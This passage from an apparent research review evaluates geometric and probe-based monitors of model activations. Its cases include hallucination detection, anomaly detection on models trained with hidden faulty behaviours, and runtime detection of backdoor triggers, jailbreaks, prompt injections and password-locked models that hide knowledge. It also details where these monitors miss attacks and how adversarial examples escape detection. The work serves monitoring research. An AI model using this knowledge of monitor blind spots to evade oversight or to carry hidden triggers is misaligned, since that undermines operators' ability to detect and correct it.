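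AUROC = ⅓ · (average AUROC within the domains) + ⅔ · ½.

For the hidden score, the average within the domains is 0.71, so the formula gives 0.57, the value Yeats and colleagues measured. The formula also matches their measurement for matrix entropy, at 0.56, and gives 0.58 for the attention score, where they measured 0.60. The match is only approximate evidence, because the best layer varies between domains, but the scores behave almost as if a change of domain affected them far more than the difference between right and wrong answers.

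The same problem appears in LID. In a check on 1,000 samples, Yin and colleagues obtained maximum-likelihood estimates of 9.4 for correct TriviaQA answers and 12.4 for wrong ones, compared with 14.5 and 16.6 for CoQA. Wrong answers have a higher dimension than correct ones within each dataset, but correct CoQA answers also have a higher dimension than wrong TriviaQA answers. A threshold of 11, roughly midway between the two TriviaQA values, would flag the typical correct CoQA answer.

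When Yin and colleagues calculated LID with neighbours from a different dataset, the AUROC stayed between 0.72 and 0.77, close to the values with neighbours from the same dataset. But they calculated each AUROC within a single test dataset. The result therefore shows that LID ranks the answers in a dataset about as well after a change of neighbours, but it does not establish whether one threshold would work for a mixture of datasets, as premise 4 requires.

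Yeats and colleagues propose comparing each answer with altered versions of itself:

1. Locate the answer, e.g. the number 2438.
2. Create six altered versions by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, and run the model on each.
3. Subtract the mean score of the altered versions from the original score, and divide by their standard deviation.

Suppose a correct multiplication scores 3.0 and its altered versions average 3.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, while a correct date scores 5.0 and its altered versions average 5.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The raw scores are far apart, but both adjusted scores are −2. A correct answer should score lower than its altered versions, but there is no reason to expect this of a wrong answer.

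With this adjustment, the AUROC for the smallest errors in the combined domains rose from about 0.55 to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score. The size of the improvement suggests that the activations already contained the relevant information and that differences between domains were hiding it.

The templates make this repair unusually easy. In ordinary text, a monitor would first have to find the part of the reply that needs checking, and Yeats and colleagues suggest using another language model for this. It would then need sensible alternatives. It could shift a birthday by a few days, but there is no obvious way to make a similarly small change to a paragraph of medical advice. Each check also requires running the model on six more versions. An operator willing to do that could instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the original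 and altered numbers, which requires no geometry.

The idea might carry over to LID. A monitor could compare an answer's LID with that of altered answers to the same question, so that differences between datasets would largely cancel. This would need testing, because the remaining difference may be too small to detect when an estimate from a few hundred neighbours is noisy and altering a single digit may barely change the activation. Until then, a separate threshold for each type of question is a simpler remedy, provided the monitor can identify the type.

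### A shift in one direction

Trained probes often do far better than these scores. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) offer an explanation in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They gave three language models, each with about 7 billion weights, factual and hallucinated answers from three datasets. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each kind of answer and took the direction δ from the factual average to the hallucinated one.

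An activation's position along the direction δ alone gave a mean AUROC of 0.834. When Lee and colleagues removed that direction from the activations, an ordinary linear classifier dropped to 0.499, about chance. A linear probe on all the coordinates, with a penalty on large weights, reached 0.952 at the best layer. Twelve more complicated designs did no better. Answer length alone reached at most 0.610, so length does not account for the result.

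Neighbour distances and local intrinsic dimension (LID) are poorly suited to detecting this pattern. The centres of the two groups lie 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along δ, but this direction accounts for less than 3% of the total variation in the activations. The remaining variation can hide the shift in a Euclidean distance, as in the earlier example with 768 directions. LID ignores direction. If every wrong answer moved by the same amount in the same direction, the distances among the wrong answers would not change, and their distances to the right answers might change only slightly.

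Methods that do not learn from labelled answers did much worse in the same tests, with mean AUROCs from 0.500 to 0.660. These methods did not include LID. LLM-Check, the detector from which Yeats and colleagues took the hidden and attention scores, got exactly 0.500 on all three datasets. Lee and colleagues caution that they tested several methods outside the setting their developers intended. A result this uniform may reflect how they adapted LLM-Check more than the method itself.

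The probes depend heavily on the data. The δ directions from different datasets were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.12, so there is little reason to expect a probe that works on one kind of hallucination to work on another. Ready-made answers were also a poor substitute for a model's own. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues achieved an AUROC of 0.943 on ready-made answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but the same direction gave 0.477 on 817 answers that the model had written itself.

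This is a small test with one model, but it weakens the evidence from answers the model only read, including the 0.96 from Yeats and colleagues. A deployed monitor has to assess text that the model itself generates. Probes that Wang and colleagues trained on such text had average AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.88, and that range is a more realistic guide than 0.95.

### What activations add to the output

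Even a good score from activations may tell an operator little that the output had not already revealed. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured what activations add. They first trained a combined baseline on the question, the answer's text and format, the token probabilities, the agreement between repeated answers and, where available, the model's stated confidence. They then trained a second detector that also received the score of a probe on the activations. If S is the baseline and H the activations, the added value is

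gain = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S).

They used two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model has to give the catalogue number of a described attack technique or software weakness, and an error is a number that does not exist. The other task is a multiple-choice test. With the full text of the response in the baseline, the results were:

| Task and model | Output only | Activations only | Both | Gain | Share of remaining gap to 1 |
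|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 16% |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |

The probe's AUROC is highest on the recall task, at 0.944, but this is a gain of only 0.002 because the baseline leaves almost no room for improvement. In all four cases, the activations close about a seventh to a sixth of the remaining gap (last column, calculated from the paper's figures).

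The recall baseline is also unusually strong. For Qwen, a classifier that used only the catalogue number the model had given reached 0.983. The same numbers could appear in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could learn to recognise particular false ones. Li and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how well the detectors would handle numbers absent from the training data.

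How much the activations add depends on what else the operator records. For Llama's multiple-choice answers, the gain from activations was 0.060 when the baseline contained only the text of the chosen option, and 0.039 when it also contained the model's explanation. Removing the token probabilities and repeated answers made the gain larger but the combined detector worse. Comparing activations with a weak baseline can therefore make them look more valuable.

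A neighbourhood statistic would probably add less than these probes, since it uses the same activations without labels. It might add more, though, because a linear probe cannot calculate a neighbour distance and could miss something that the distance captures. Replacing H with LID and measuring the gain over a full output baseline would settle the question. Yin and colleagues compared LID with semantic entropy, which shows which is better alone but not whether they catch the same errors. A similar choice of signals arises in robot monitoring, where FIPER combines the unfamiliarity of what the robot observes with its uncertainty about what to do next.

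### Finding where long reasoning fails

Some models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and an operator would like to know where that reasoning went wrong as well as whether it did. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden-state probes could locate these failures on hard mathematics problems, using two versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion weights.

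The researchers restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and counted how often it reached the correct answer. This sorted the failures into three kinds. In a capability gap, the model hardly ever succeeds even from the start. In a near miss, the model can still reach the correct answer throughout the attempt. In the remaining cases, the model can recover until one particular step, after which it has little or no chance of success.

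A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that saw only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The probe was reliably better, but by less than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance would count as evidence that it used information from the activations.

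The probe was worst at detecting failures that hinged on one step, where a timely warning would help most. With the alarm set to go off when predicted correctness fell below 50%, it missed 81% of these failures in the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 47% of near misses. A stricter alarm would catch more of both but also raise more false alarms.

A second probe on the same activations, trained with the success rates of restarted attempts, reversed this order and gave near misses the higher predicted correctness more often than not. The two probes' training also differed in other ways, so Subhnil and colleagues cannot say which difference caused the reversal. The reversal does show that the kind of failure a monitor tends to miss can depend on its training, even when it reads the same activations.

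No single probe located the decisive step better than a rule that picked a late step based only on the attempt's length. For the smaller model, a probe trained to find that step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. These were trained probes, so the result does not rule out a geometric signal at the decisive step. The rule is still a useful minimum standard, because any score that tends to rise towards the end of an attempt could appear to locate errors merely because the errors come late.

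### Faults in generated images

Image generators provide a separate test of LID, which is measured differently in them. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) looked for faults such as hands with six fingers.

The estimate of LID needs no stored neighbours. The method adds a little noise to a finished picture and uses the model to predict that noise. The model can detect noise that pushes the picture away from anything it would generate, but not noise that turns the picture into another plausible one, because the result looks just as valid. If each noise coordinate has a variance of 1, each direction of plausible change therefore adds about 1 to the expected squared error, and the total estimates the number of such directions.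 On this account, a six-fingered hand has a high dimension because the model treats the number of fingers as something that can vary.

In a test on 128 generated pictures, LID separated faulty hands from good ones better than two competing scores did. Its AUROC was much lower on four other collections: 0.57 for animal faces, 0.60 for human faces, 0.61 for simple shapes and 0.66 for handwritten digits. Sobieski and colleagues chose the noise level that worked best on each collection, so even these figures may be slightly optimistic.

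Reducing LID during generation had a more striking effect, cutting the share of faulty hands from 29.3% to 9.0% and of faulty human faces from 8.2% to 4.2%. The change for animal faces, from 6.9% to 5.9%, was within the margin of error. The experiment suggests that excess dimension helps cause some of these faults. It is weaker evidence for using LID as a monitor, because a correction can reduce faults on average even when the score cannot reliably identify which pictures are faulty.

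Sobieski and colleagues again had difficulty setting a threshold when they tested Stable Diffusion XL, a general-purpose image generator. On 64 pictures from a prompt chosen to produce faulty hands, their correction reduced the share with faults from 77.1% to 53.1%, but no single setting worked for every kind of fault. They suggest that a correct hand in front of an elaborate pattern can have the same LID as a hand with an extra finger against a plain background. A single threshold would treat the two pictures alike, so a monitor would have to compare each picture's LID with those of pictures of similar complexity.

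## Evidence from unusual behaviour and hostile prompts

Because a geometric monitor needs no examples of failure, it might catch a new kind of failure the first time it occurs. Researchers have tested this idea on models with hidden faulty behaviours and on prompts written to make a model misbehave. In the results below, nobody had tuned the inputs or models to evade the monitor, so these results bear on premises 1 to 4 but not on premise 5.

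### Learning from trusted cases only

Mechanistic anomaly detection, a problem Paul Christiano described in 2022, means using a model's internal activity to detect when it is producing an answer in a different way than usual. A developer records activations from cases where the model's behaviour is trustworthy, then treats a new case as suspicious if its activations do not fit the pattern. The developer does not have to predict what will trigger the unusual behaviour.

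Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models they had trained to answer in two ways. If a prompt mentions someone from one group, such as Alice, the model should answer correctly. If it mentions someone from another group, such as Bob, the model should follow a faulty heuristic that gives the right answer to only some questions. The question sets cover arithmetic, science, the hemisphere a city lies in, whether a character thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another. The team trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Llama 3.1 8B on each set.

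The detectors learned only from prompts with Alice-like names and questions from the easiest quarter of each set. The test used questions from the hardest quarter, with both kinds of name, and measured how often a prompt with a Bob-like name got a higher anomaly score than one with an Alice-like name. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones.

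### A shortcut in the names

An earlier version of the benchmark used only the names Alice and Bob. EleutherAI, the research group that developed the benchmark, reports that a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on this version. But every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score by flagging any prompt that lacked "Alice", even with no information about how the model reached its answer.

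To remove this shortcut, Johnston and colleagues created 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts use four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts use the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. Every test name is therefore new to the detector, so novelty alone no longer distinguishes the anomalous prompts. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, detection became worse or stayed the same on every question set except modular addition, and became much worse on many. Part of the earlier success therefore probably came from recognising a name.

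The models were trained on all 32 names and have to identify a name's group before answering, so their activations probably encode the group. Even with the new names, a detector could therefore flag the group instead of the faulty reasoning that follows.

### Near-perfect on arithmetic, often near chance elsewhere

The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a new activation with the density around its neighbours, had an average AUROC of 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. For Mahalanobis distance the figures were 0.816 and 0.741. The averages hide large differences between question sets. These are the results for the local outlier factor, with scores combined across layers:

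| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 0.999* | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | 0.915 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres | 0.846 | 0.583* |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.488 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.572* |
| Inference between sentences | 0.513 | 0.558* |

An asterisk marks cases in which the model did not properly learn to treat the two groups of names differently. The published averages match the column means with these cases included, although a detector should have had little to find in them. Without them, the averages are 0.827 for Mistral and 0.843 for Llama, so the gap between the two models depends on whether these cases are counted. A real difference remains on city populations, where both models learned the faulty heuristic but the detector worked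 almost perfectly on one and barely better than chance on the other.

Johnston and colleagues also measured how strongly each model had learned its quirk by switching the name in a question and recording how far the model's predictions moved towards the other group's answer. On Llama, the poorly detected quirks were generally weak, except for the sentiment quirk, which was strong.

In the modular addition task on Mistral, the name had little effect on the model's behaviour, yet the local outlier factor separated the two groups of prompts almost perfectly. The detector must have picked up something other than the faulty behaviour, and the type of name is an obvious candidate.

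Another comparison suggests that the score does not track wrong answers. On Mistral, the AUROC was 0.841 for questions where the faulty heuristic gives the right answer and 0.807 for those where it does not. On Llama, the figures were 0.763 and 0.768. The detector therefore separates the two groups about as well whether or not the heuristic gives the right answer. This is useful to a developer who wants to know when the model has changed its method, but an operator who wants to catch wrong answers would consider many of the alarms false.

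A control experiment could show whether the detector responds to the name or to the reasoning. Researchers could train a model to answer correctly for both groups, but in formal language for one and casual language for the other. If the detector separated the groups equally well, there would be little reason to think it had detected faulty reasoning in the original test.

### Different scores that fail together

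Johnston and colleagues compared the AUROCs of the local outlier factor and Mahalanobis distance across question sets and layers and found a correlation of 0.97. Although the two scores use the reference set in different ways, they succeed and fail in the same situations. Each point in the comparison summarises a whole test, so the correlation does not show that they flag the same individual inputs. Still, an operator who added a neighbourhood statistic such as the local outlier factor to a Mahalanobis detector could not expect it to work on the question sets where Mahalanobis distance fails.

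There is also no clear sign that the more local score, the local outlier factor, is better. In EleutherAI's earlier account of the same kind of experiment on Mistral, it averaged 0.846, compared with 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance.

Both scores depend on how far apart the two groups of activations are. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the groups' centres by the total variance. Their Mahalanobis detectors never did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The main exception was science, which may be due to an accident in the data, where more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy questions and "false" in the hard ones.

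Changing what the detector measures made more difference than changing the score. Attribution patching estimates how much replacing the output of a given part of the network would change the model's answer. For Mistral on inference between sentences, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on these estimated effects. Across question sets and layers, the correlation with the Mahalanobis detector was only 0.60. Overall, however, detection worked less well with the effects than with activations, and simply combining the two did not help.

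Detection is easier if the failure has already occurred many times. Johnston and colleagues also tested "offline" detectors, which use the whole unlabelled test set as well as the trusted cases, so they can look for directions in which the new activations vary unusually. The best offline detector averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It reached 0.975 on sentiment with Mistral, compared with 0.658 for the local outlier factor. An operator could use such a detector to review a month of logs, but it cannot catch the first failure as it happens.

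### Unusual changes from layer to layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, also use only trusted examples, but measure how the activation changes between layers:

1. Run 200 trusted prompts through the model. At the last token of each, subtract every layer's activation from the next layer's.
2. Record the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate of these changes. For a new prompt, express each coordinate's departure from the mean in standard deviations, and combine them into one number per layer.
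3. Combine the numbers for all layers into a single score with a Mahalanobis distance, corrected for the small sample.
4. Set the threshold so that about 10% of the trusted prompts would exceed it. If a new prompt exceeds it, return a fixed safe message before the model writes anything.

The model's speed stayed within 0.1% of normal with the monitor running. Min and colleagues tested the method on four models with three kinds of threat. The first is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an odd word or a particular style. On average, 0.9% of triggered prompts got past the monitor on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B, 1.3% on Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2% on Llama-3-8B.

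The averages for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama each leave out one backdoor, for which about 77% of triggered prompts went undetected. Including them raises the averages to 6.8% and 9.4%. Min and colleagues excluded these cases because the Llama model had also begun producing the backdoor's output on ordinary prompts, and they saw the same pattern on Qwen. When this happens, the "trusted" examples are no longer reliable, and triggered prompts no longer stand out from them. An operator who did not know about the backdoor could not exclude such a case. Misgeneralization can cause the same difficulty, because the model also applies the faulty rule to inputs it gets right.

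Combining the layers protects against a bad choice of layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, a version using only one late layer let through 14.2% of triggered prompts, compared with 0.9% for the full method.

The false positive rate is a serious weakness. The target was 10%, but the averages for backdoors ranged from 12.5% to 15.7%. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to chance variation in a sample of 200, but by chance the rate should fall below the target about as often as above it, and all four averages are above it. If 0.1% of requests are hostile and the monitor catches every one, a false positive rate of 15% means fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. The threshold also depends on the type of text. Trusted examples from general instruction data did not work for email or programming questions, so each use needs its own reference set.

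### Harmful content, odd wording and added text

The second threat is the jailbreak, a prompt that tries to talk a model out of its refusals. Min and colleagues tested three kinds, along with harmful requests in plain words as a control. The monitor flagged the following shares:

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play as an unrestricted AI | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
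| Harmful request with a gibberish suffix | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request in plain words | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Trusted prompts (false alarms) | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

On Llama, the monitor flags plainly worded harmful requests only about twice as often as trusted prompts, so most of the signal comes from how the jailbreaks are worded. On Qwen2.5-14B, the subject of the request is nearly enough to trigger a flag by itself, or perhaps the trigger is the difference between these requests and the instruction data in the reference set. Neither result shows that the monitor detects misbehaviour, because a model may well refuse a plainly worded harmful request.

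Odd wording also seems to play a large part, because the largest departures for the gibberish suffixes and the unrestricted-AI prompts occurred in the first six layers. Min and colleagues think that unusual sequences of tokens disrupt the model's initial processing. Harmless requests with the same suffixes and role-play could test this. If the monitor flagged a request for a cake recipe as often as a request for a weapon, it would be detecting the wording. A second test would compare jailbreaks that worked with similar ones that the model refused.

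A backdoor trigger also changes both the text and the model's behaviour, so the signal could reflect either. Running the triggered prompts through a copy of the model without the backdoor would separate the two effects. The backdoor signal was strongest on average in the last third of the layers, closer to the output, which makes a change in behaviour a more plausible explanation than it is for the jailbreaks.

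The third threat is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the model has to process. Min and colleagues controlled for topic by comparing each email or programming question with a copy that contained an added instruction. The monitor flagged every copy with an instruction in ordinary language, on all four models. When the added text contained malicious code, the monitor again flagged every email, but it flagged only 43% of the programming questions on Llama, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B and 91% on Gemma, compared with all of them on Qwen2.5-14B. In one programming question on Llama, the malicious code lowered the score from 4.24 to 3.65, well below the threshold of 5.57. Code looks out of place in an email but not among other code, so on the smaller models the monitor seems to depend partly on how badly the added text fits its surroundings.

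Length does not seem to explain these results. Every injected copy is longer than its original, but longer additions tended to raise the score less, with correlations from −0.17 to −0.67. Any abrupt addition might still raise the score, and inserting a harmless sentence in the same position would test that.

Min and colleagues' score measures how far a prompt's profile across layers lies from the centre of the trusted profiles. They do not regard it as a detector of every failure, because factual errors may instead make the profile more spread out. Detecting those errors would require a different version of the score.

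### Dimension as a sign of hostility

Prompt-level dimension, which describes the cloud of token activations within one prompt, also distinguishes hostile prompts from ordinary ones, but the method requires labelled attacks for training. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the dimension at each layer of Llama 3 8B. For prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 94%, 92% and 90% on three collections. Two language models built to screen prompts scored between 52% and 80% on the same data.

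Prompt length may explain the classifiers' accuracy on the second collection, which contains jailbreaks and harmless prompts. When the team trained and tested classifiers on prompts within a range of only 100 tokens, such as 300 to 400, accuracy fell from 92% to between 59% and 68%. These prompts were also shorter, which makes the dimension estimates less reliable and could also have lowered accuracy. Comparing long hostile prompts with harmless ones of the same length would separate the two possible causes.

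Topic is a more obvious problem in the third collection. The hostile prompts come from a set of jailbreaks, while the harmless texts come from the Pile, a large collection of documents from many sources. A classifier could do well by distinguishing instructions to a chatbot from ordinary documents. Harmless instructions to a chatbot would be a fairer comparison. Viswanathan and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one collection often worked on another. This makes it less likely that the classifiers relied on a quirk of one collection, but the same difference in style could separate the two classes in all three.

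Odd wording can also raise the dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in ordinary texts with random ones, and the average dimension rose. Across texts, dimension also increased with surprisal, a measure of how improbable the words are according to the model. A jailbreak full of strange phrases could therefore have a high dimension because of its odd wording, as a badly scanned document could. One could test this by giving a classifier the surprisal first and then measuring how much adding the dimension improves its predictions. A related measure, the uncertainty of the predictions read from each layer, achieved 96% and 98% on the first and third collections without any geometry, but only 65% on the second.

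*CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines local intrinsic dimension (LID) with curvature. Its detector processes each prompt with a separate small network instead of reading the activations of the model it protects. This network was trained to tell which of four collections a harmless prompt comes from. A prompt's LID depends on its nearest neighbours in that network. The curvature measure uses the angle between the vectors for consecutive words, with more weight for longer vectors, and is higher when the meaning shifts abruptly.

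A classifier trained on these measures caught all 1,319 hostile prompts in the test and wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,200 harmless ones. The average local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) was 19.5 for hostile prompts and 3.5 for harmless ones. When Yung and colleagues replaced the classifier with local outlier factor or a similar method that learns only from harmless prompts, accuracy fell to about 90%. This much weaker result is the relevant one for new kinds of attack.

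Even that figure may overstate how well the detector recognises hostility. The small network learned to separate four collections of harmless prompts, and the harmless prompts in the test came from the same four. A harmless prompt from another collection might also land far from its neighbours and get a high LID. The detector also caught 99.3% of hostile prompts in nine other languages, such as Korean and Swahili, but the harmless prompts still came from the original English collections, so it could have achieved this by flagging every prompt that was not in English. Testing it on harmless prompts from new collections and in the same nine languages would settle both questions.

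Yung and colleagues ruled out two simpler measures. The dimension of all the words in a prompt had a correlation of 0.92 with the prompt's length and did not separate hostile from harmless prompts. The average LID of individual words also failed to separate them, because most of the words' nearest neighbours were punctuation and common words such as "the".

### The shape of a group of prompts

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) uses persistent homology, which describes the shape of a cloud of points at many scales. The method connects any two points closer than a chosen distance, then gradually increases that distance. Separate pieces join, and rings of points form loops that later fill in. Persistent homology records the distances at which each piece or loop appears and disappears.

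Fay and colleagues applied this to the last-token activations of clean prompts and of prompts poisoned with injected instructions, in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They drew 64 groups of 4,096 activations of each kind and summarised the record for each group as a set of numbers. A linear classifier then separated clean groups from poisoned ones with perfect accuracy at every layer tested in all six models. In the poisoned groups, the pieces joined at larger distances, so the activations were more spread out, and there were usually fewer but longer-lasting loops.

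These results concern whole groups, so they do not show that a monitor could judge a single prompt. Every group was also entirely clean or entirely poisoned. If 0.1% of real traffic were hostile, a group of 4,096 prompts would contain about four hostile ones, which might not change the group's shape noticeably. The perfect accuracy is also less informative because the classifier was probably tested on many activations that had appeared in its training groups. The collection holds just over 62,000 examples, but 64 groups of 4,096 require about 262,000 activations of each kind, so the groups must overlap heavily.

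Fay and colleagues found that ordinary linear classifiers were enough to detect single hostile prompts. On Mistral 7B, classifiers that used one raw activation were at least 99.5% accurate from the eighth layer on. Like the classifier for groups of prompts, they had to be trained on labelled attacks.

The poisoned groups may have been more spread out because their topics were more varied. Each poisoned prompt contains a second task, and these tasks come from several different benchmarks. Adding equally varied but harmless text to the clean prompts would test this explanation and also control for length. In a second experiment, Fay and colleagues trained models to hide what they knew unless the prompt contained a password, and again found a difference in shape. This difference could also come from the text, since only some prompts contain the password. Testing this would require a comparison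 with a password that has no effect.

They also calculated a neighbourhood statistic that comes closer to what a monitor needs. For each prompt, they measured how much its nearest neighbours varied outside their main direction, expressed as a ratio. In the middle layers, this ratio was higher than for clean prompts when the model followed or ignored the injected instruction, and lower when it refused. An alarm for high values would therefore tend to flag ignored attacks as well as successful ones.

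## The local-dimension detector for adversarial images

In the experiments so far, nobody had designed an input to get past the monitor. One geometric monitor has a longer history. Its developers tested it against an attack aimed at the monitor itself, and other researchers then examined it again. It uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to detect adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define them by two conditions. If x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, c the network's label and c* the true label, then

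D(x, x′) is small, and c(x′) ≠ c*(x),

where D measures the difference between two pictures. A person still sees a frog, for example, but the network answers "truck".

### Why a small change could raise the dimension

Ma and colleagues, who proposed the detector, expect an attack to push a picture off the low-dimensional surface where natural pictures of its kind lie. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and an attacker can change all of them, but photographs of frogs vary in far fewer ways. The LID of an ordinary frog picture should therefore be about the dimension of the surface where frog pictures lie.

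The altered picture stays close to the frog surface, so some of its neighbours are frogs. If nearly all of them were frogs, the network would probably still classify the picture as a frog. Ma and colleagues therefore expect the neighbours to come from several surfaces, which together extend in more directions than any single surface does.

Suppose the stored activations of frogs lie one unit apart on a line, and those of trucks lie directly opposite on a parallel line four units away. A new activation on the frog line, halfway between two stored ones, has an LID estimate of 1.2 from its five nearest neighbours. If it moves two units towards the trucks, the estimate rises to 6.5. Without the trucks it would rise only to 3.6, so leaving the frog line and having neighbours on both lines each account for about half the increase.

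This argument describes only what is likely. If the activation landed on the truck line, its estimated local dimension would again be 1.2. The sheep in the meadow was an example of the same difficulty, because a mislabelled picture can have ordinary neighbours of the wrong class.

### The detector and its first results

The detector estimates a picture's LID at every layer by comparing it with a minibatch of 100 normal pictures, then gives the values to a logistic regression classifier, which takes a weighted sum of them. To train the classifier, Ma and colleagues made two copies of each normal picture: an adversarial one, and a noisy one with random changes about as large as the adversarial changes. They labelled the adversarial copies as bad and the normal and noisy pictures as good.

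They tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10, using five kinds of attack. On the strongest attack, the AUROC was 0.992 for MNIST, 0.989 for CIFAR-10 and 0.976 for SVHN. A detector that combined local density with the network's uncertainty reached 0.954, 0.938 and 0.907. The LID detector's lowest scores, about 0.82, were on two other kinds of adversarial CIFAR-10 example. When trained only on the simplest attack, it still scored between 0.82 and 0.93 on the other four, which suggested that a raised local dimension is common to different kinds of adversarial example.

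These results supported premise 2, since 100 reference pictures were enough to score a single input. The noisy copies were a useful control for premise 3, because a detector that reacted to any change in the pixels would have flagged them too. But Ma and colleagues had discarded every unaltered test picture that the network mislabelled, about 15% of the test pictures on CIFAR-10, so their results don't show whether LID detects ordinary errors.

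Their explanation is hard to reconcile with where the signal appears. LID at a single layer detected the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 better than chance only in the last eight of 26 layers, and it worked best in the last one. That layer holds ten probabilities that add up to 1, so its points fill at most nine dimensions, however many pixels the attacker can change. The LID estimate may have been high there because the altered images lay at similar distances from all their neighbours, which raises the estimate whatever the true dimension.

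### A property of the examples tested

Ma and colleagues called their detector a proof of concept. They mainly aimed to characterize adversarial examples, not to build a defence, and they used each attack's default settings. Later tests showed how much the detector's performance depended on the choice of examples.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that the detector caught 89% of one kind of CIFAR-10 example but only 43% of another. Its detection rate for the first kind fell to about 40% as the examples became stronger. They had trained a separate detector for each kind and strength, so unfamiliar examples don't explain the low rates. The detector that caught 43% had an AUROC of 0.82, the same as in Ma and colleagues' weakest cases, so a detector with that AUROC can miss more than half of the examples.

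Athalye and colleagues had already tested the detector on a different set of adversarial images. It classified 97% of them as benign, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Its recall was therefore 3% at a false positive rate of 2%, hardly better than flagging images at random.

Nobody had tuned these images against the detector, so premise 5 was not at issue. The failure counts against premise 1, because the network mislabelled nearly all the images and their LID values gave almost no sign of it. Athalye and colleagues asked whether a high LID is a fundamental characteristic of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks. On this evidence, not all adversarial examples have a high LID.

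Tests on larger networks support the same conclusion. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, trained and tested the original detector on six attacks. One of the two it detected worst was the attack that Ma and colleagues had considered strongest, which it had detected almost perfectly in 2018. The AUROC for that attack was now 0.91 on CIFAR-10, 0.56 on CIFAR-100 and 0.62 on ImageNet. For three other attacks, it was 1.00 on ImageNet.

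Premise 4 held up even less well. When Lorenz and colleagues trained the ImageNet detector on either of its two worst kinds of adversarial image and tested it on three of the others, the AUROC was between 0.00 and 0.012. The detector ranked almost every adversarial image as less suspicious than almost every clean one. The signal was strong but ran in the opposite direction from the one the classifier had learned, so no threshold on that score could have worked for both the training and test kinds.

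Lorenz and colleagues also built an improved version that uses a more flexible classifier. It keeps the logarithm of each neighbour's relative distance as a separate value, whereas LID averages these logarithms. Its AUROC was 1.00 on all three datasets for every kind of adversarial example when the detector was trained on that kind. On ImageNet, detectors trained on one kind had average AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.84 on the others. Lorenz and colleagues write that they "do not claim to have solved the actual problem", because an attacker might disguise the examples.

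A broader comparison, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), found that the original detector, when trained on certain attacks, raised many false alarms on every dataset except MNIST. Later work still repeats the 2018 finding without mentioning these limits. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) cites it as showing that adversarial samples have abnormally high LID, and *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) lists LID among existing detection methods.

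### When a change has to raise the dimension

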